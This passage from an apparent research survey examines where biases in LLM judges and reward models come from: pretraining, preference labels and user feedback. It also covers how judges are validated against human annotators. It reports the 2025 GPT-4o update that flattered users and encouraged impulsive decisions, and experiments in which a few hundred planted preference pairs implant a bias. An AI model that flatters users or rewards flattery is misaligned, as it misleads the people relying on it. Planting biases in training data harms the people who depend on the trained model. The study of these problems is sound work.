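Single words about values are very different from a judge's preference for length or confidence. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested a much broader set of 32 cognitive biases, although their models made decisions rather than graded answers. In one test of anchoring, the model plays a manager deciding how much to allocate for some purpose. The biased version adds an opening question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the answers to the two versions, scaled to between −1 and 1.

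Two open models, OLMo and T5, had developed different biases after their developers tuned them on different instruction datasets. Itzhak and colleagues also tuned each model on the other's dataset, and repeated every run with three random seeds. Biases should be similar in models tuned on the same dataset if the instructions caused them, or in models with the same pretraining if that was the cause.

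The pretrained model mattered more than the instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well each way of grouping the models fitted their biases. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random groups scored 0.014. They found the same order in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

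A score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlapped a lot. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, and this experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining data. The biases were not all present before tuning. On one test of whether a believable conclusion affects how a model judges a valid argument, both models scored close to zero before tuning. Afterwards, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50, and most models kept their family's direction of bias when the instruction data changed. Pretraining seems to have affected how the models responded to tuning, so the same tuning data could produce different biases in different models.

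Both experiments show that two judges can differ systematically for reasons unrelated to their annotators. Neither experiment shows that pretraining causes the familiar biases of judges. Itzhak and colleagues varied instructions paired with example answers, not preference labels, and Christian and colleagues kept the labels fixed.

### Following two models through training

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) looked for the training stage at which a judge's tendencies appear. It used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage. In both families, pretraining is followed by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then by preference tuning. OLMo-2 has a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

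The main question was whether training teaches a judge to favour predictable writing, as one might expect if annotators have the typicality bias that *Verbalized Sampling* describes. Every version of each model wrote very short stories, then judged 200 pairs written by the other model family.

Nik Khah and Bahreini measured predictability much as *Verbalized Sampling* did, by the average log-probability that a language model assigned to each token of a story. They reversed the sign to get a surprise score, so predictable stories have low scores. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the total, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. They gave the model the writing prompt before the story, because otherwise the opening words of any story look surprising and short stories score too high. Without the prompt, one story consisting only of the word "Silence" scored 6.2.

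Pretrained models can't reliably follow an instruction to grade, so the researchers showed the judge two stories, followed by an unfinished sentence about which response was more creative, and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They ran both story orders and averaged the results. In a second version, the unfinished sentence was about which response was better.

Before a judge was relied on, it had to prefer a story to the same words in random order in at least 80% of 60 pairs. A model that can't judge at all will seem to have no bias. If training then makes it competent, the training will seem to have introduced the bias, even though only the model's competence has changed.

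For each judge, they fitted a regression:

chance of picking story X = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means the judge favours the more predictable story, and a positive c means it favours the longer one. The table gives the results for the first and last stages. All figures except those in the last column are for the question about which story is better.

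| Judge | Preferred intact story to scrambled | Surprise (b) | Length (c) | Length (c), asked which is more creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, pretrained | 100% | −0.057 | −0.069 | +0.005 |
| OLMo-2, final | 98% | −0.069 | −0.158 | +0.108 |
| Zephyr, pretrained | 97% | +0.024 | +0.071 | +0.121 |
| Zephyr, final | 98% | +0.076 | +0.175 | +0.202 |

Training barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. OLMo-2's preference grew slightly, and Zephyr's shrank. With only ten writing prompts, the estimates are imprecise, so Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated the largest increase consistent with the data. The upper bound was 2.7 percentage points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. Before training, OLMo-2's preference was about 2.6 points on an average pair, so the data can't rule out that training doubled it.

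The effect of training on length preference depended on the question. When asked which story was more creative, judges in both families favoured longer stories more after training. When asked which was better, Zephyr did too, but OLMo-2 moved further towards shorter ones. The order of the stories also mattered more after training. On the creativity question, swapping the order shifted OLMo-2's answers by an average of 0.15 before training and 0.37 after it. For Zephyr, the average shift rose from 0.15 to 0.21.

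The creativity results need some caution, because every trained judge failed the competence check on that question. Most picked their favoured slot, and the fine-tuned Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, perhaps because it took "creative" to mean "unusual". These judges did at least give varied answers on real stories. But among judges that passed the check, only Zephyr's preference for length increased.

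The pairs are also flawed because each one set a story from one stage of training against a story from another, and later stages write more predictably. A judge that favours predictable stories is therefore hard to distinguish from one that favours stories from later stages. When Nik Khah and Bahreini adjusted for stage, some of the slopes changed sign. They tried to make cleaner pairs from a single version of Zephyr, but three of the eight less predictable stories they read contained serious breaks in logic. Reading blind, they preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs, so a judge that did the same would not necessarily be biased.

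### Whose labels the tuning used

A bias that grows during preference tuning need not have come from people. Zephyr's preference data came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 chose the winning answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that winning answers in that dataset averaged 198 words and losing ones 175. Zephyr's length slope rose from 0.071 to 0.090 during supervised fine-tuning, then to 0.175 during preference tuning on those labels. This fits inheritance quite well, but the direct source would be GPT-4. Nik Khah and Bahreini do not say who labelled OLMo-2's preference data, so we can't attribute its results to human annotators either.

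Most of the change in OLMo-2 happened before preference tuning, so preference labels could not have caused it. On the creativity question, its length slope rose from 0.005 to 0.078 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 0.102 after preference tuning.

The models' writing also changed early. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr's stories were about 25% less surprising, as measured by an outside model, and they stayed at about that level after preference tuning. OLMo-2's stories became 9% less surprising after fine-tuning, then slightly more surprising after preference tuning. But annotators could still have influenced the writing indirectly if the example answers used for fine-tuning came from models that had already gone through preference tuning.

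### Planting a preference for formatting

Altering the labels is the most direct way to find out what a judge learns from them. Zhang and colleagues tested bold text and lists this way. For each format, they took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and removed every pair in which either answer used it. Then they added a small number of new pairs in which the answers differed only in that the winner used the format. They trained reward models on these mixtures and tested each on 200 counterfactual pairs per format. A reward model with no preference for the format would pick the formatted version half the time.

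| Training data | Picked bold | Picked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Formatted pairs removed | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| Plus 0.14% planted pairs | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Plus 0.35% planted pairs | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| Plus 0.70% planted pairs | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| Original data, nothing removed | 89.0% | 92.5% |

Planting a few hundred pairs, 0.7% of the data, was enough to create a strong preference for bold text. *BiasTrojan* (2026) likewise finds that a few hundred biased examples can sway a judge.

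The first row suggests that a slight preference for bold remains even when the data contain no bold text. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a real bias, but it may be chance. With 200 pairs, a neutral reward model would often land a few points from 50%, and a second reward model trained after removing both formats picked bold 49% of the time. Nearly all of the preference for formatting therefore seems to come from the preference data. Removing the formatted pairs also cut the dataset by 57% and made the reward model less accurate, so format is not the only difference from the original comparison. But a smaller dataset alone seems unlikely to turn a 92.5% preference for lists into roughly 50%.

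The way a reward model learns helps explain why so few pairs have such a large effect. When two answers differ only in bold text, the model can predict the winner only by rewarding bold text. Ordinary pairs differ in hundreds of ways, so the model learns much less from them about any one feature. The test pairs also differ only in format, which magnifies the effect. The same may have happened with structure in the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

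Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to tune a Llama model that already used a lot of bold text and lists. Every reward model made it use more, even the one trained without any formatted pairs. That reward model had little or no preference for formatting itself, so the increase probably had another cause. The reward model may have favored some other quality that Llama's formatted answers tended to have. Tuning can therefore give a model a habit that the labels never directly rewarded.

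### Flipping the labels of real annotators

GPT-4 chose the winners in the original UltraFeedback pairs, and the researchers chose them in the planted pairs. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, started with human choices instead. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and, in a fifth of them, simulated annotators who always choose the longer answer. Many of those labels already favoured the longer answer, so this reversed only 6.56% of the 15,000 labels. They then trained two reward models from the same Llama model, one on the original labels and one on the altered labels.

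They tested both reward models on a separate set of human choices. Where people had picked the shorter answer, accuracy fell from 58.5% with the original labels to 49.9% with the altered ones. Where people had picked the longer answer, it rose from 41.8% to 44.9%. Together, these figures mean that training on the altered labels raised the rate at which the reward model picked the longer answer from about 42% to about 47%. The share of training labels favouring the longer answer had risen by 6.56 percentage points, so the judge learned most of the added bias but did not amplify it.

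Even with the original labels, however, the reward model agreed with people on only about 49% of the test pairs, no better than guessing. It also leaned towards shorter answers, although people chose the longer one in 57% of those pairs. The experiment shows that flipped labels can push a reward model towards longer answers, but a more accurate model might respond differently.

Min and colleagues ran a similar test for sycophancy. Language models rated how sycophantic each answer was, and the researchers reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic answer. On the 171 pairs where people had preferred the less sycophantic answer, the reward model's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 55.6%, a difference of only 12 pairs. Where people had preferred the more sycophantic answer, accuracy stayed at 74.0%, though a reward model that had learned to favour sycophancy should have done better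 there. The altered labels may simply have made the reward model worse. Reversing the same number of labels at random would help distinguish the two explanations.

Min and colleagues also traced the influence of the original labels without altering any. An influence function estimates how a reward model's errors on a chosen test set would change if one training pair counted slightly more. They used it to find the 100 pairs that most worsened the reward model's performance where people had preferred the shorter answer. Four people, including two of the researchers, then judged these pairs again without seeing the original labels. They disagreed with the original choice in 47 cases, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100.

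This is useful evidence because it connects a reward model's errors on short answers to particular choices that real annotators made and other people reject. It doesn't establish why the annotators made those choices. Some may have been swayed by length, and others may have clicked the wrong button.

### Which biases have a known cause

Of these biases, the preference for length has the strongest causal evidence linking it to human labels. It disappeared when Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths in the WebGPT and Stack data, both labelled by people. Min and colleagues' results with flipped labels also support the link, with the reservations above. But the preference may also have other sources. Zephyr's preference for length grew while it learned from GPT-4, and the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on automatically labelled data kept its preference even after they balanced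 the lengths.

The evidence linking formatting bias to preference data is about as strong, but the labels in that experiment came from GPT-4 and the researchers. People could pass on the same preference if they held it strongly enough, though this experiment can't show that they do. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker, because the planted labels had an ambiguous effect and the positive weight on sycophancy in *From Constitutions to Control* arose without any direct human labels.

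The difference between Llama and Gemma over agency and communion comes from their base models. The decision biases that Itzhak and colleagues studied also come from the base models, but to a lesser extent. The growing effect of display order has no established cause. None of these experiments deliberately added a preference for jargon or a confident tone to the labels, so the evidence linking those biases in judges to annotators is still weaker.

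A few hundred pairs can create a preference for bold text, while tens of thousands fail to erase a preference for "Freedom". This is probably because the planted pairs were all about bold text, whereas few ordinary preference pairs depend on whether freedom matters more than love. If so, labels have the most influence on preferences about features that regularly distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, and other preferences come from the pretrained model.

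## Observations of judges at work beside human raters

Outsiders can't run such experiments on most of the judges in everyday use, but they can show a judge and a group of people the same pairs of answers and compare their choices. A judge that had simply copied people would have the same biases at about the same strength and make mistakes on the same pairs.

### Mistakes that judges have in common

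*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve prompted judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Fifteen annotators chose the better answer, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They took about 12 minutes per pair, so they were probably less rushed than the crowdworkers of 2023. The judges, all from 2025 or earlier, include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

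The five best judges agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) more than with the human annotators (kappa 0.28). When one of the five contradicted the annotator, another did too on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that differed from the annotator's.

This pattern is only weak evidence against copying, because a single annotator labelled each pair. If all five judges had learned exactly what most annotators prefer, they would always agree with one another but often disagree with any single annotator, just as the annotators in *JudgmentBench* often disagreed with the majority of their colleagues. The pattern therefore fits judges that copied the majority's preferences about as well as it fits judges with biases of their own. Distinguishing the two would require several annotators per pair.

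The shared mistakes don't seem to come from one company's data. Judges from the same model family agreed with each other barely more than judges from different families (0.30 against 0.29). In 57% of the cases where the judges unanimously disagreed with the annotator, they picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie.

### Length

On average, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people chose it in 60.2%. The first row below gives the human rate. The other rows show how many percentage points each judge was above or below people on the same comparisons.

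| | All seven languages | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People chose the longer answer | 60.2% | 53.9% | 77.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 | +14.5 | +7.0 | +16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | +9.4 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | −4.4 | +0.1 | +12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | +4.8 | −2.4 | +8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | +5.0 | −11.2 | +3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 | +0.7 | −11.5 | +0.5 |

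Overall, ten of the twelve judges favoured length more than people did. The two exceptions, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, may only seem more resistant to length, because both are weak judges that often failed to give a usable verdict. When Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, Qwen2.5-7B picked the first answer both times in 46% of comparisons. A judge that chooses by position picks the longer answer half the time, so it looks less biased towards length than people are. GPT-5 is a better example of a judge that favours length less than people do, though only in English and, by a smaller margin, in Yoruba.

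Some of the judges' apparent excess preference for longer answers may arise because they declared far fewer ties than people did. The rate at which people preferred the longer answer seems to count a tie as half a choice for each answer, which pulls it towards 50%. In French, annotators called 95% of the naturalness comparisons ties, so their rate had to be close to 50% whatever they thought of length, and the judges' rate was 12.6 points higher. The judges' average preference for length exceeded people's in every language except Hindi and Yoruba, where annotators declared the fewest ties (29% and 35%, compared with 49% to 59% in the other languages).

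Some of the gap between judges and people is probably real, though. On overall quality, where annotators declared ties only 14% of the time, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often when the lengths were within 25% of each other. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

When the annotator called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Thresholding would produce this pattern. The annotators may also have slightly preferred the longer answers in these pairs, but the option of a tie let them keep that preference out of the labels.

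*MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares models that hold spoken conversations, reports similar results, with a length bias of 17.3% for judges and 12.9% for people. In both studies, people share most of the judges' bias towards length. This is consistent with judges inheriting the bias from people and amplifying it somewhat, but also with longer answers often being better, because neither comparison separates length from content.

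A judge's preference for length can reverse depending on what the extra words contain. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one version of an answer was padded without new facts, to about 2.8 times the length on average. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer version more often, by 44 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter version more often, by 12 points, although it favoured length more than people did in *PRIMEAPE*. With 50 pairs, 12 points is a difference of only six choices, but Claude clearly doesn't favour padding the way Llama does. No people judged these pairs, so the results can't show which judge is closer to human taste.

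### Markdown

Soumik also made pairs with the same content in two formats, plain prose and markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. For 30 of these pairs, Soumik and one volunteer each chose the version they would rather read and use. The table compares their choices with those of five judges. The last column is the remainder after choices for prose and for markdown, presumably ties.

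| | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% |

Llama chose prose in only one of the 23 pairs where it picked a winner, so its 73% understates its preference. GPT-4o's preference nearly matched that of the two people.

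A judge that chooses markdown in 29 of 30 pairs has shown a strong preference for it. The larger set of 50 pairs, which each judge saw in both orders, confirms that the same four judges favoured markdown. But two people are far too few to establish what readers in general prefer. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik's margin of error of 13 percentage points doesn't account for the possibility that these two readers are unusual. Adding two annotators who chose markdown 90% of the time would raise the human average to about 73%.

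Other evidence suggests that many readers like structured answers. In the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, human majorities strongly preferred them. Taking the majority of three votes exaggerates individual preferences, and the audit used different questions. Even so, it remains unclear whether judges favor formatting much more than people do.

The judges' preference for markdown also varied by subject. Claude chose markdown in every maths pair but had no overall preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose. Soumik suggests that judges may be responding to a real gain in readability on technical questions. A human baseline for each subject would help test this, but 30 pairs spread over five subjects are too few to provide one.

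### Biases with no obvious human counterpart

Some of the judges' biases are hard to explain as copies of human ones. In *MTalk-Bench*, people showed almost no preference for either position, while Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the answer at the top by 4.7%. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* saw each pair of answers in both orders, and they picked whichever came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second answer.

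Testing judges with pairs of identical answers can miss position bias. Soumik ran such a test and found almost none, since a judge can easily call identical answers a tie. Order can matter a lot when the answers differ. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges kept their verdict after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons on average.

Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. Mikhailov and colleagues measured how much more often a judge chose such answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges, because all judges might favour a particular model's answers more than people do. Nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model showed self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. But GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points and marked down GPT-4's by 7.0, so belonging to the same family doesn't fully explain the bias.

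People have no model family to favour, so they can't have passed this bias on directly, but they could have done so indirectly. If a company tunes a model on its annotators' choices, the model may learn both to write in the style those annotators like and to reward that style when it grades.

### Code that developers chose

People paid to compare answers may not want the same things as people who intend to use them. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on choices that software developers had made while working. The developers chose between two completions of the code at their cursor, two edits they had requested to existing code, or two chatbot responses to a request for help. Each setting had about 500 pairs. For code completion, the researchers kept only cases where the developer had accepted the second suggestion,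 to exclude people who took the first without reading further.

The table shows how often the best judge of each kind matched the developer, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped. Guessing would score 50%.

| Setting | Fine-tuned judge | Prompted judge | Reward model | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 63.3% | 68.1% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| Code edits | 56.1% | 54.1% | 47.0% | 66.7% |
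| Chat | 67.4% | 66.8% | 53.4% | 70.0% |

The best judge in each setting was 6 to 18 percentage points better than guessing. Accuracy over all pairs was much lower for most judges, apparently because a verdict that changed with the order of the pair counted as an error. Even the majority vote of several human annotators often failed to predict the developer's choice. The annotators' figures are rough because they come from only 30 pairs per setting, but they suggest that some of the disagreement concerns things only the developer knew, such as a team's conventions.

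Fine-tuned judges did not reliably beat prompted ones. Mittal and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges' shortcomings aren't due only to training data or a lack of specialisation. The result is weak evidence about human labels in particular, since many fine-tuned judges learned from labels that other models wrote.

To find out what the judges and developers valued, Mittal and colleagues drew up ten criteria for each setting, partly from engineers' comments and partly with a language model. GPT-5.1 marked which answer in each pair did better on each criterion. The researchers fitted separate logistic regressions to the developers' choices and to each judge's choices, and compared the weights. When they pooled the judges, the weights differed significantly on eight criteria.

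For code completion, judges put more weight than developers on whether the code's logic matched the expected behaviour, and less on whether the code was explicit and easy to follow. In one example, a developer chose a completion that spelled out the starting case, while five of eight judges preferred a more compact version. In chat, judges gave too much weight to explanations of the code and too little to detail specific to the developer's problem. Despite instructions to ignore length, judges favoured longer explanations, while developers favoured shorter ones.

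Individual judges also differed from developers in opposite directions. On code edits, DeepSeek-R1 gave less weight than developers did to explicit, clear code, and Skywork Critic gave it more. Mittal and colleagues list 35 such differences between a single judge and the developers. With 13 judges and 30 criteria, chance would produce about 20 at their significance threshold, so the pooled results are more reliable.

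A judge can differ sharply from one group of people because it learned the preferences of another. The judges reward long explanations that these developers dislike, possibly because the people who labelled the judges' training data liked them. An annotator who isn't going to use the code has more reason to value an explanation than a developer who wants to paste it in and move on.

### Why the cause stays hidden

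HUB-J, a method described in *Auditing the Judge* (2026), searches cases where people and a judge disagree for features that might explain why. It then takes cases where they agree, changes the input in a controlled way, and measures how far the judge's decision shifts. This can reveal biases that nobody thought to list in advance, and it measures their strength. But because the search starts from disagreements, it will tend to miss any bias that the judge shares with people.

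Larger samples won't solve the problem of tracing a bias to its source. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offer a useful way to see why. They assume that people's choices reflect a hidden score for each answer, and that a judge's score has this form:

judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

Here β measures how closely the judge follows people, and γ is the extra weight it gives to a feature such as length. If γ is positive, the judge favours length more than its agreement with people implies. With enough human labels, researchers can estimate both numbers and test whether γ differs from zero.

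Suppose the human score is quality plus 0.3 for every extra hundred words, where the 0.3 is pure bias. If β is 1 and γ is 0.2, the judge's score is quality plus 0.5 for every extra hundred words. The judge may have learned the 0.3 from human labels and exaggerated it during training. Or it may have learned nothing about length from the labels and picked up the whole 0.5 in pretraining. Both histories produce the same score for every answer, so no collection of verdicts can distinguish them.

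A γ of zero doesn't show where the judge's preference came from either. The judge might have copied the annotators' 0.3, or pretraining might have given it the same preference by coincidence. When GPT-5 favours length less than people do in English, it may have a bias against length, or it may have learned a human bias only partly. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that a gap between judges and people can also reflect a bias in the people. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know what data the judge learned from, or change that data.

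### Flattery from user feedback

OpenAI had that knowledge when one of its own models became sycophantic. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The first explanation in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

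OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

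In this case, people's reactions were used as a training signal and helped push a widely used model towards flattery. The case does not concern a judge's verdicts, and OpenAI did not report how any judge graded flattering answers before or after the update. OpenAI also did not isolate the effect of the buttons, and the update changed how the model used memory and recent data as well. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

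The prompted judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose agreeable answers more often than people did, but nothing connects that result to this update. Training on rewards evidently doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. The main reward signal is a counterexample, although OpenAI did not say how much of it came from human labels.

OpenAI's checks failed partly because they also relied on users' approval. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It released the model because its other evaluations looked good and the users who tried it liked it.

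## What goes wrong when biased labels are used to test judges

Tests of judges often share the weakness of OpenAI's checks, because they also rely on people's approval. Developers usually compare a judge's verdicts with human labels, so if the labels contain a bias, a judge that shares the bias scores higher for it. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the established benchmarks for judges and several newer ones still use raw agreement as their main measure.

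### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers, and a careful check could establish which answer in each pair is better. The annotators choose the better answer in 80 pairs and the longer, worse answer in the other 20. A developer then uses their labels to test four judges.

| Judge | Agreement with the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the annotators, mistakes included | 100% | 80% |
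| Makes half of the annotators' mistakes and no others | 90% | 90% |
| Makes no mistakes | 80% | 100% |
| Makes 20 mistakes at random | about 68% | 80% |

The developer would choose the copy over the perfect judge. The judge with random mistakes is as accurate as the copy but scores 32 points lower, because most of its mistakes fall on pairs that the annotators got right.

When there are only two options and no ties, the general rule is

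agreement = 1 − h − j + 2s

where h is the share of pairs that the annotators get wrong, j is the share that the judge gets wrong, and s is the share that both get wrong. Shared mistakes therefore raise the score. With h at 20%, a judge that agrees with the labels 90% of the time could have any accuracy from 70% to 90%. A judge that agrees only 80% of the time could have any accuracy from 60% to 100%, so it may well be the better one.

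Random mistakes in the labels do less harm than biases. They lower the scores of good judges, but a judge can't learn to repeat them, so with enough pairs the most accurate judge still gets the highest score.

The same problem affects attempts to improve a judge. If the developer removes the copy's preference for length, its agreement with the labels falls from 100% to 80%, so the correction seems to make the judge worse. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that removing a feature that both people and judges value can widen the gap between judges and people. They conclude that corrections should be relative to human preferences if the aim is to match people. That makes sense for matters of taste, but in this example it would leave 20 mistakes in place.

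### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

An agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test of whether the judge represents a group of annotators about as well as an individual member does. The test needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 labelled items are usually enough.

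The test sets one annotator aside and measures, for each item, how well the judge's label and that annotator's label each match the remaining annotators' labels. It then calculates the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.

Because a judge is cheaper than an annotator, the test subtracts an allowance from the annotator's share. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The judge beats the annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's reduced share. The test repeats this for every annotator, corrects for multiple comparisons, and passes the judge if it beats at least half of the annotators.

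Suppose the judge and two annotators pick the long wrong answer to the lightning question, while a third annotator looks up the claim and picks the short correct one. If each annotator is set aside in turn and compared with the judge on agreement with the other two, the judge ties with the first two annotators. It beats the third, the only one who was right, because it matches both of the others and the third matches neither.

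Calderon and colleagues prove that the judge that scores best on this test always predicts the annotators' majority vote, or their average if the labels are scores. In the example with 100 pairs, suppose three annotators all make the same 20 mistakes. The judge that copies their labels matches them on every pair and passes. By the test's scoring, the perfect judge does at least as well as each annotator on 80% of pairs, while each annotator does at least as well as the perfect judge on 100%. The perfect judge fails because this gap of 0.2 is at least as large as the largest suggested allowance.

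The test is designed for cases where nobody has the correct labels, so it uses the annotators' collective answer instead. Passing therefore justifies using the judge rather than recruiting another annotator from the same pool, but it doesn't show that the pool's labels are correct. Calderon and colleagues recommend using expert annotators where possible. They also offer a version that checks whether the judge or a group of non-experts comes closer to one trusted expert's labels. This version could expose a bias that the non-experts have and the expert lacks.

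They tried six models on ten datasets, and every dataset except MT-Bench had at least one model that passed. In MT-Bench, experts compared conversations with two chatbots, which is the closest of the ten tasks to what LLM judges usually do.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for datasets in which each annotator labels only a few items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether disagreement among the three rises by no more than about 10%. With the best prompt for each judge and dataset, judges passed in 95 of 201 combinations. Omar and colleagues state that the test can't detect errors that a judge shares with the annotators.

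They tested 45 combinations of model and prompt on an image-labelling task with known answers. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This offers limited reassurance about biased labels, because people were right 94% of the time on this task, so a judge had few human mistakes to copy.

The other result comes from a simulation in which people and judges tended to make the same errors. Judges less accurate than the people still passed only 2% of the time. However, the simulated bias affected which wrong label a mistaken annotator chose, not how likely annotators were to make mistakes, so the right label generally remained the most common. A strong preference for length, by contrast, can lead most annotators to choose the wrong label.

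When agreement between annotators is low, a judge that answers at random can pass the test. In another simulation, such a judge passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human agreement was below 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2, as it is in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs.

### Tests with known answers

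One way to avoid the annotators' biases is to use pairs in which the better answer doesn't depend on anyone's preference. LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, has an adversarial section built from such pairs. Feng and colleagues describe each pair as having one correct answer and one written to be superficially appealing. The lightning pair would fit well among them, and a judge that has learned to reward confidence and length would fail on it, no matter how many annotators share that habit.

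RewardBench 2 covers a wider range. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases on factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties section, each case has one good answer and three worse ones, so a judge that guesses at random scores 25%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models score much lower on it than on the first RewardBench, and that even the top models struggle with instruction following, maths and factuality.

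Some of these subjects depend on human judgment more than others. Anyone can check a sum, or whether an answer has the three paragraphs the user asked for. But someone has to decide which requests a model should refuse, and a judge that agrees with that person about safety could still be wrong.

Testing judges on questions with known answers also leaves out much of what they do. A request for a wedding speech or advice about a difficult colleague has no answer key, and length, flattery and polish can influence a verdict most on such requests. A judge may also reliably reject false answers but still favour the longest of several true ones.

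Adversarial pairs can mislead too. If the longer answer is wrong in every pair, a judge that always picks the shorter answer gets a perfect score. Scores on these pairs also don't measure how often a judge would go wrong in ordinary use, where appealing answers are often good.

A judge with a high score isn't necessarily useful for training either. The first RewardBench included LLMBar's adversarial pairs and pairs of correct and buggy code. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models when used for training.

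### SAGE, a test without labels

Feng and colleagues proposed testing judges without an answer key. Their test, SAGE, checks whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with one another. It presents several answers to the same question in pairs and shows each pair in both orders. The judge can choose either answer or call a tie.

The first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order of the two answers is swapped. The second, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The table shows how three judges might compare answers A, B and C. Each judge gives six verdicts, two for each pair.

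| Judge | A and B | B and C | A and C | Instability | Order violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | A both times | B both times | A both times | 0 | 0 |
| Swayed by position | A both times | B both times | Whichever comes first | 0.33 | 1 |
| Circular | A both times | B both times | C both times | 0 | 2 |

SAGE has 650 questions from RewardBench 2 and real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six answers, which make 15 pairs and 30 verdicts. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the differences are subtler. Feng and colleagues tested thirteen prompted judges, all from 2025 or earlier, and recruited 20 graduate-level annotators to judge a sample of 50 questions.

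| | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Order violations, easy | Order violations, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.091 | 4.079 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.158 | 6.700 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.410 | 8.869 |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.239 | 6.523 |

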